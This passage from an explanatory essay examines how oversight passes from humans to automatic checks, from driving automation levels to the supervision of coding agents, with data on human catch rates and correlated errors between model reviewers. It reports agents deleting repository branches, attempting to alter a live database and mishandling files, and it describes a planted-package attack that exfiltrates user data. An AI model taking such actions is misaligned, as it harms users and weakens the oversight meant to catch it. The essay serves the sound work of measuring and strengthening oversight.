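Weak demand is thus partly due to the difficulty of the handover. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) similarly attributes the system's limited appeal to its price and narrow domain, and describes the handover problem as "managed rather than solved". Liability is also unclear. S&P Global has published a complaint that nobody has defined an unsuccessful handover. Mercedes accepted responsibility for failures of Drive Pilot but not for a driver's failure of care, and it is uncertain how much care a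 driver allowed to look away still owes.

Carmakers have not abandoned Level 3 for good. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a Level 4 system in a prototype robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. In China, Caixin's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025) describes a pilot fleet of 46 cars in Chongqing. TechInsights (2026) calls China the only major market still actively testing Level 3, and classes these trials as preparation for Level 4 rather than commercial launches.

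### A higher number does not mean a safer car

SAE treats its level numbers as labels and rejects the conclusion that drivers are safer at Level 4 than at Level 2. Airports have run Level 4 shuttles on enclosed tracks for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more advanced technology.

In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that J3016 is not a safety standard, and that a Level 2 or Level 3 car that does only the minimum it describes is unlikely to be safe. Under J3016, for example, a Level 3 system switches off "an appropriate time" after asking the user to take over, and an automatic stop is optional. A car could therefore stop driving itself while its user slept and still count as Level 3. Safety requirements have to come from elsewhere, such as California's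 rules or the UN regulation whose approval China Daily reported in June in *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), Koopman attributes much of the public confusion to the levels' engineering point of view. He would classify cars by what their users are responsible for. Koopman and Wendling also disagree about "Level 2+", a marketing term for advanced Level 2 systems. Wendling says there is no such thing, because a driver either has to pay attention or doesn't. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposes using the term for Level 2 systems that can also turn at junctions, and regulating them together with Level 3. Mercedes's coming US system seems to qualify, since it will drive from start to destination under direct supervision, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing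 Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

Wendling is right about who is responsible. But when a car handles almost the whole trip, the driver has little to do except wait for a rare mistake. A manufacturer that relies on that driver should have to show that people can do the job. Koopman's proposal is more useful for this purpose.

### The same boundary in other fields

IBM described a similar boundary more than a decade before SAE published its first levels in 2014. Its autonomic computing programme aimed to build computer systems that manage and repair themselves. *The Dawning of the Autonomic Computing Era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) sets out five levels. At the basic level (1), skilled staff work from scattered system data. At the managed level (2), tools bring the data together, but staff still analyse it and act. At the predictive level (3), the system finds patterns and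 recommends a repair, which staff approve and start. At the adaptive level (4), the system makes the repair, and staff check whether the service meets its targets. At the autonomic level (5), business policies govern the system, and staff concentrate on what the business needs.

On IBM's scale, software takes over monitoring before it takes over acting, whereas cars steer themselves long before they monitor the road. An organisation can therefore use software to monitor all its servers without relying on that software to catch its own mistakes. At the predictive level, staff can reject a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it, but at the adaptive level the software makes the wrong repair before staff can reject it.

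The telecom industry's scale is closer to SAE's. TM Forum, an industry association, ranks networks from 0 to 5 by whether people or systems carry out changes, gather information, analyse it, make decisions and set goals. At level 2, people and systems share information gathering. At level 3, the system gathers information alone but shares analysis and decisions with people. At level 4, it does all three alone. The scale has no separate entry for the fallback, and a car's fallback would not suit a network anyway. An operator can't switch off a phone network and wait, because callers couldn't reach the emergency services. The nearest thing to a safe state is usually the last configuration that worked.

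The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides each of its three AI levels in two. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them. At Level 2B, the system can decide and act, but a person supervises it. Monitoring passes to the machine at Level 3A, where the person steps in only after an alert. At Level 3B, nobody supervises. EASA's 2024 guidance gave detailed objectives only for Levels 1 and 2.

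These scales line up only roughly:

| Scale | A person watches, at least in part | The machine watches and a person can step in | The machine watches and responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, driving | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| IBM, computer systems | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| TM Forum, networks | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| EASA, aviation | 1A–2B | 3A | 3B |

### Five questions for any system

Someone who wants to find this boundary in a system without an official scale can ask five questions:

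1. Who detects that something has gone wrong?
2. Who responds?
3. How fast must the response be?
4. What safe state does it lead to?
5. In what domain do these answers hold?

Monitoring has passed to the machine if people rely on it to detect problems. If they also rely on it to respond and reach a safe state, it has taken over the fallback as well. When a person has too little time to prevent harm, such as half a second, only the machine can respond, even if the operating manual assigns the response to a person.

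The answers may differ between kinds of failure, as they do for a radar fault and a burst tyre in a Level 3 car, so it is better to go through the questions for each serious failure than once for the whole system. The table below gives plausible answers for a Level 3 car, the overnight coding agent after its company has stopped requiring approval for merges, and an imaginary system that renews repeat prescriptions without a doctor's signature.

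| | Level 3 car | Coding agent | Prescription system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects? | The car, except for obvious mechanical faults | Tests before the merge, automatic monitoring afterwards | Automatic checks of the patient's record |
| Who responds? | The car in an emergency, otherwise the user | An automatic rollback, or a programmer if that fails | The system holds the renewal and a doctor decides |
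| How fast? | At once in an emergency, within seconds after a request | Within minutes for most visible faults | Before the patient takes a wrong dose or runs out |
| What safe state? | Stopped, preferably away from traffic | The last working version, with the agent paused | Depends on the drug |
| What domain? | Slow traffic on approved motorways | Small fixes to well-tested code | Listed drugs at an unchanged dose for stable patients |

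If the second row changes so that the manufacturer promises the car will always respond, the car becomes Level 4 and must be able to reach a safe state everywhere in its domain. The manufacturer can make this easier by shrinking the domain. For example, allowing the system only on roads with a continuous hard shoulder would remove the problem of the bridge, although the car would still need backup power and computing.

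For the coding agent, the first question is the hardest to answer honestly. Suppose a fix makes the billing system overcharge a few customers, and no test covers that case. The company may believe its tests will catch the error, but either a customer will notice it or nobody will. The company has then removed the human supervisor without putting a self-monitoring system in place.

Pausing the agent is not always safe either. If it stops halfway through converting a customer database to a new format, the product may be unable to read half the records. Engineers can avoid this by having the agent convert a copy and switch the product to it only when the full conversion passes its checks. If that isn't possible, database conversions should stay outside the agent's domain.

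The prescription system can hold any doubtful renewal until a doctor looks at it. This is a safe state for a hay fever tablet, but a patient who runs out of insulin or epilepsy medicine can become dangerously ill, so waiting may do as much harm as a wrong decision. Renewing the drug automatically may also be dangerous, for instance if a new blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. For some drugs, the clinic could create a safe state by supplying a few days' worth at the existing dose while a doctor reviews the case. If even a short supply of a drug is too risky, a doctor should handle its renewals from the start.

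Aircraft have a similar problem because they cannot stop in the air. After a fault, a system that flies one without supervision needs enough working equipment to keep flying until it lands, possibly an hour later. Designers can sometimes provide this by duplicating parts, which adds expense and weight.

Other actions, such as publishing private data or giving a patient a drug, have no safe state once complete. They need a person's approval beforehand, or an automatic check good enough to replace it.

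## Measuring how many errors the human supervisor catches

Whether an automatic check is good enough to replace a person's approval depends on how many errors the person was catching. A check that misses 11 percent of dangerous actions would be much worse than a supervisor who misses 2 percent, but much better than one who misses 86 percent. An organisation that has never tested its supervisors can easily believe they miss 2 percent when they actually miss 86 percent.

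Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies this reasoning to its own product. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks Claude Code's riskier actions instead of the user. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

A supervisor can fail to see an error, see it without recognising it, or recognise it too late. The real catch rate is therefore a product:

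catch rate = share of errors seen × share of those recognised × share of those stopped in time

If a supervisor sees 80 percent of errors, recognises 70 percent of those and stops 80 percent of the ones they recognise, they catch only about 45 percent of all errors.

### Why people are poor monitors of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why industrial operators struggle to supervise automatic plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and the job of watching the machine.

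Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

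A company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, however well they concentrate, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Skills also fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like an inexperienced one when they have to take over, just when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

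This argument is based on experience in process plants and includes no measured catch rate. A programmer who approves an agent's commands also has more to do than an operator watching a steady dial. Still, reviewing a long run of harmless prompts is fairly similar to watching a display that rarely changes.

Researchers call insufficient checking of automation "automation complacency". According to a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automation for attention. Most people who supervise a coding agent are in this position, since they use the agent partly to free themselves for other work. A supervisor who catches most errors in a test without other tasks may therefore catch far fewer during ordinary work.

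Approval prompts also have weaknesses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears, and that they may not understand a request they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

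A supervisor's confidence and the number of checks they run are poor guides to how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

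### How long drivers take to respond

Driving research has the best measurements of whether people act in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments in which a driver had to take control after an alert or a critical event. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and reports an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 mean take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers almost 100 metres in the average time.

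Much of this variation depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average response. Drivers who had their eyes closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones, and those who got only a visual alert took 1.41 seconds longer than those who heard a sound, though each of these two results comes from five or fewer studies. Drivers also took longer when they had more time, so a slow response doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have responded faster.

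These averages make drivers look safer than they are. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and the slowest drivers are most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues point out that an accident may come from an extreme case, such as a sleeping driver, which can't be seen in an average. Most of the experiments also took place in simulators. Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, even if that movement is a dangerous swerve.

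A manufacturer therefore has to allow more time than the average driver needs. Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the expected takeover time plus a buffer. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, but the review cites evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. Researchers have suggested budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed a comparison, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. However, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

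A correct response that comes too late counts as a miss in a supervisor's catch rate. For example, a programmer who notices a bad command a second after the agent has run it and deleted a database has not caught the error.

### A study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct comparison of people with an automatic check. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no harm.

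The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
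| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits the research on repeated warnings, although some of it might have another cause. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, the testers who met it late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

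Real users also approve nearly everything. Anthropic found that they accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts (its earlier article gave 93 percent). Most of those actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command. A plan is easier to understand than a line of shell code, and users see far fewer of them. Some of these rejections surely reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many errors users catch.

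Many dangerous commands never reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If users caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the other sessions, and such commands were equally common in both, their overall catch rate would be only about 10 percent. The actual rate may be even lower, because nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written standing rules that let the agent run any shell command, or code in languages such as Python, which can do much the same.

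The study doesn't show whether tired testers lose skill or merely become less suspicious, because Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. Using the 3 percent of prompts that real users reject as the testers' false alarm rate gives a sensitivity, d′, of about −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78, well below the 2.12 of the imaginary checker in the earlier example. This estimate is very rough because it combines rates from different groups of people, and users may reject a safe command simply because they don't want it.

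### What a person adds as a second check

Keeping both the check and the person would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone. Somebody would have to answer every prompt to stop just six more commands. Adding the check to the person is far more useful, since it cuts the number of missed commands from 910 to 110.

The 13.6 percent catch rate overstates how often a person stops a command that the check has missed. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5 percent. If people and the check had failed independently, testers would have stopped about 16. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the 95 percent confidence interval for 6 out of 116 is about 2 to 11 percent, which is below 13.6. People and the check probably tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous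 than others.

The testers did not know the check's verdict, so the study is an imperfect guide to how well a person would review commands after the check. Someone who knows that a machine has already approved a command may look at it less carefully, but reviewing only a few commands a day may leave them more attentive than testers who had just answered 50 prompts. An organisation that wants to keep a human reviewer should probably change what that person reviews. Showing them plans, or a few high-stakes actions with the likely effects explained, seems more promising than asking them to repeat the check's work.

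### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It had a commercial interest in the outcome, so other researchers should repeat the experiment. A small scoring bias can't explain a gap between 14 and 89 percent, but the choice of testers and commands could still have a large effect.

The testers had no stake in the code. A programmer whose own customers' data is at risk would presumably be more careful, so the study may understate how many dangerous commands such a person would catch. But the testers could also have done better than people at work, because they knew that someone was evaluating them and because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to catch than subtle ones.

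Real sessions offer some support. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users did have a stake in their work, but they chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs, so the check can't explain the whole difference.

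The study also planted only one kind of error, a dangerous command visible in a permission prompt. It did not measure how well people find a wrong calculation in finished code or a flaw in a plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve customers.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts the main conclusion of Anthropic's article in a blog post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

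Willison is more worried about deliberate attacks than accidents. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them also sends the user's data to an attacker. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person reading the prompt would have much the same trouble, because the command looks like ordinary setup. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects the user even when every checker fails.

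### How experienced users supervise

If people are bad at approving individual commands, they might do better by watching the work as a whole. Experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's February 2026 usage study had moved in this direction, approving fewer individual actions but interrupting more often.

Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent were made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. So a rising interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are catching a larger share of errors.

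Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the shift may come from people learning they can change that setting. Software also suits this style of supervision because people can test it before release. In fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or take another form.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, and should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. That is reasonable given the results with the testers, but an organisation that switches to monitoring also needs to measure what share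 of errors its supervisors catch.

### Running a planted-error test

An organisation can test its supervisors by planting known errors in their normal work and counting how many they stop. Records of past incidents are a good source of test errors because they show what the system actually does wrong. Anthropic's internal log, for example, describes one agent that deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to alter the structure of a live database. The test should include both subtle and obvious errors, with a separate catch rate for each, since a single average would depend mostly on how many easy ones the organisers picked.

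Each planted error needs an error-free counterpart so that the test also measures false alarms. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test of an automatic auditor. The researchers prepared 12 programming tasks, each in a clean version and one with a planted defect, and finalized the materials and criteria before the main test began. A person then confirmed that the defects were real, which took about five minutes per pair. The same preparation would work for testing people. The errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, which Anthropic achieved by changing only the text on the screen.

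Supervisors should know that tests happen, but not when or what kind of error to expect. Whoever scores doubtful responses should not know which version the supervisor saw. Planted errors must also be rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because the operators will stop trusting the computer. A supervisor who meets a planted error every hour will also start looking for them, so the test will measure someone far more alert than usual. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded one second faster the second time they had to take over. Planting one error per session, as Anthropic's study did, largely avoids this problem.

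Test sessions should be as long as real ones, the supervisor should be doing their usual other work, and the errors should appear at random points. A test limited to the start of Anthropic's sessions would have measured a catch rate of about 17 percent, more than three times the rate after 50 prompts.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the answer is. For a catch rate p measured on n errors, a common 95 percent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

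(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 9–22% |
| 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 11.6–15.8% |

The first row shows the automatic auditor's result, which is consistent with missing anywhere from one in twenty to nearly half of such defects. A hundred errors are enough to distinguish a supervisor who catches 14 percent of them from one who catches half. Comparing a supervisor's catch rate at the start and end of a session takes roughly a hundred errors at each point.

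The formula assumes that the results are independent, which is often false. Suppose 20 supervisors each face 10 planted errors, giving 200 results. A careless supervisor will miss many of their 10, so these results contain less information than 200 results from different people. To correct for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With ρ at 0.2, the 200 results contain about as much information as 71 independent ones. Using the same few errors for everyone creates a similar problem, even if each person sees just one.

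Correcting for clustering can overturn a finding. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared versions of an AI code-review system on eight cases with planted defects, and its main result disappeared after this correction. With only eight cases, a simple test of which version did better on each would have reached statistical significance only if the versions differed on at least six cases, all in the same direction.

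Finally, the organisation should run its automatic check on the same errors and record which ones the supervisor stopped and which ones the check stopped. This shows how many errors only the supervisor caught, which cannot be worked out from two separate catch rates. Anthropic's testers, for example, blocked only six commands that the check had not already blocked. The test covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, so when a real error comes to light later, it is worth finding out whether a supervisor saw and approved it.

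## Building checks that catch the system's own errors

An organisation that knows how many errors its supervisors catch can start building automatic checks to do the same job. Every kind of check misses some errors, so designers need to know which ones and whether the next check will miss them too. The coding agent whose fix makes a billing system overcharge a few customers is a good test case, because the code runs without crashing.

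### Fixed tests and rules

A fixed test runs the software on a known input and compares the result with a known answer. A rule requires or forbids something regardless of the input, such as "never delete a customer record". Both are predictable and take few resources to run, and an engineer can read them to see exactly what they check. But they catch only errors that somebody anticipated. If no test includes a customer with two discounts, the tests won't catch a fix that adds the discounts incorrectly.

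Passing a set of tests is also weaker evidence that a program is correct than it seems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write a missile-defence program and kept only the 48 versions that passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, each version failed 387 times on average. A program with that failure rate has about a 93 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

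A rule about results can catch bugs that nobody anticipated. For example, a rule that no invoice may exceed the list price would stop any fix that breaks it. But the rule needs correct information. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check this without any AI. A rule that a driverless car must keep a metre away from pedestrians is harder to enforce, because the car has to detect the pedestrian first. If its perception software misses someone, the check will pass even if the car is too close.

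### Confidence estimates and abstention

A system can also estimate how likely each answer is to be right and abstain when the estimate is too low, usually by escalating the case to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970. Abstaining more often leaves fewer errors but also less finished work. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

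coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1]

Here f(x) is the system's answer to case x, y is the correct answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system answers.

Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 documents and would get 100 wrong if it handled them all. Its errors are concentrated among the documents it is least sure about:

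| The agent answers when its confidence is | Documents answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any level | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| At least 80% | 800 | 30 | 80% | 3.75% |
| At least 95% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |

Going from the first row to the last removes 95 errors but gives people 500 documents to sort. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore insists on reporting both measures, since a system that never answers makes no errors and would look excellent on error rate alone.

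The best threshold depends on costs. If correcting a misrouted document costs €50 and an expert review costs €2, the agent should abstain whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2/50, or 4 percent. This assumes that the expert is always right and that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is correct.

Abstention only catches errors the agent is unsure about, so it misses the five in the last row, which the agent made with high confidence. The billing agent might ask a programmer about an ambiguous discount policy, but if it has confidently misread the policy, it will carry on without asking.

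### Review by the same model

Developers can ask a model to check its own work, either in the same session or in a fresh one that contains only the finished result. A fresh session, like the one the Claude Code team uses for code review, keeps the model from following its earlier reasoning. This is good for catching slips, such as a forgotten case or a misnamed variable. It doesn't fill gaps in what the model learned in training, so a model that misunderstands a tax rule will probably misunderstand it again.

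*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) used models' verdicts on their own answers to decide when they should abstain. This worked well for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the model answered 80 percent of the questions, its error rate on those was 27.1 percent, compared with 36.9 percent when abstention was based on the average likelihood of the answer's words. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, self-review lowered the error rate only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent, and using the answer's total likelihood did better, at 37.5 percent. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned a misconception will also judge it correct, although two tests of a small model can't establish that.

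A system can also check its own answers for contradictions, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check misses the error.

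### Review by a separate model

A different model has different weaknesses, so it should catch some errors that the first one misses in its own work. But language models from different companies are more alike than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

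Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it could not recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong. An organisation that uses a small, cheap model to check a powerful one should expect many false alarms on the hard cases where the powerful model is most useful.

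The probability that two checks both miss an error depends on their miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each check misses 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent:

| Correlation between misses | Errors both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
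|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

A designer who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 will therefore underestimate the number of missed errors by a factor of more than five.

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers and found somewhat higher averages of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a slightly cautious assumption. However, these studies mostly had models answer questions or judge fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors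 may correlate more when one model reviews what another has written.

Using a different family of model helped surprisingly little. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Differences in the pairs' miss rates mattered more than the change in correlation. The formula shows why an accurate checker can help more than one that makes different errors. If ρ stays at 0.5 but the second check misses only 5 percent of errors, the two together miss 3.8 percent instead of 5.5. In Anthropic's study of human testers, people's misses correlated with the automatic check's at only about 0.09, yet the people added almost nothing because they missed so much.

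Giving the reviewer different evidence may reduce shared errors more than choosing a reviewer from a different developer. If a model misreads the discount policy while fixing billing code, a second model that rereads the fix could easily accept the same misreading. A reviewer that runs last month's orders through the new code and compares the resulting invoices with the ones customers paid is much more likely to notice the error.

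### Redundant systems that compare answers

Engineers can have several systems do the same job separately and compare the results, instead of having one system review another. In software, this is called N-version programming. It catches an error only when the versions disagree, so it misses any error that leads them all to the same wrong answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Every program gave correct results in more than 99 percent of a million tests. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were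 independent. On some inputs, eight of the 27 failed together.

Ron and colleagues repeated this experiment with coding agents, using the same specification. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Writing more versions does little about ambiguity, because each new author has to interpret the same unclear sentence.

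Even so, when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of that possible gain.

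Adding more voters soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The correction for clustered test results described earlier gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

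Average correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. No method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 problems.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

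The same 15 models would have done better as an alarm that escalated every disagreement. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7 percent, and the alarm would have caught about 90 percent of those errors because at least one model had given the right answer, though it would probably have raised a great many false alarms. Kohli's results show how many items this rule can escalate. The nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9 percent of those verdicts were right. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have cut the error rate from 28 to about 9 percent but reduced coverage to 32 percent.

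Engineers were already using disagreement this way in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose flap controls ran two different programs and disconnected if the two outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Comparing two programs doesn't show which one is right, but the signals can stop a train without that information.

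### A simple system that can take over

The Simplex design combines a complex system with a simple one that engineers understand well. The complex system normally has control. A monitor hands control to the simple system when the complex one can no longer be relied on to stay safe.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they can't prove correct and a slow one they can:

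1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any.
2. When it finishes, the same component reads through the list once to check that it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead.

The result is always a correctly sorted list, however bad the fast program is. This works because checking whether a list is sorted correctly is much easier than sorting it.

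A flight controller is harder to check, since nobody can say whether each movement of a wing flap is "correct". The monitor instead predicts where a command would take the aircraft, and rejects the command if a simpler controller could not recover the aircraft from there. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller of its own and a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. In normal flight, the aircraft should stay within the limits the simpler controller can handle.

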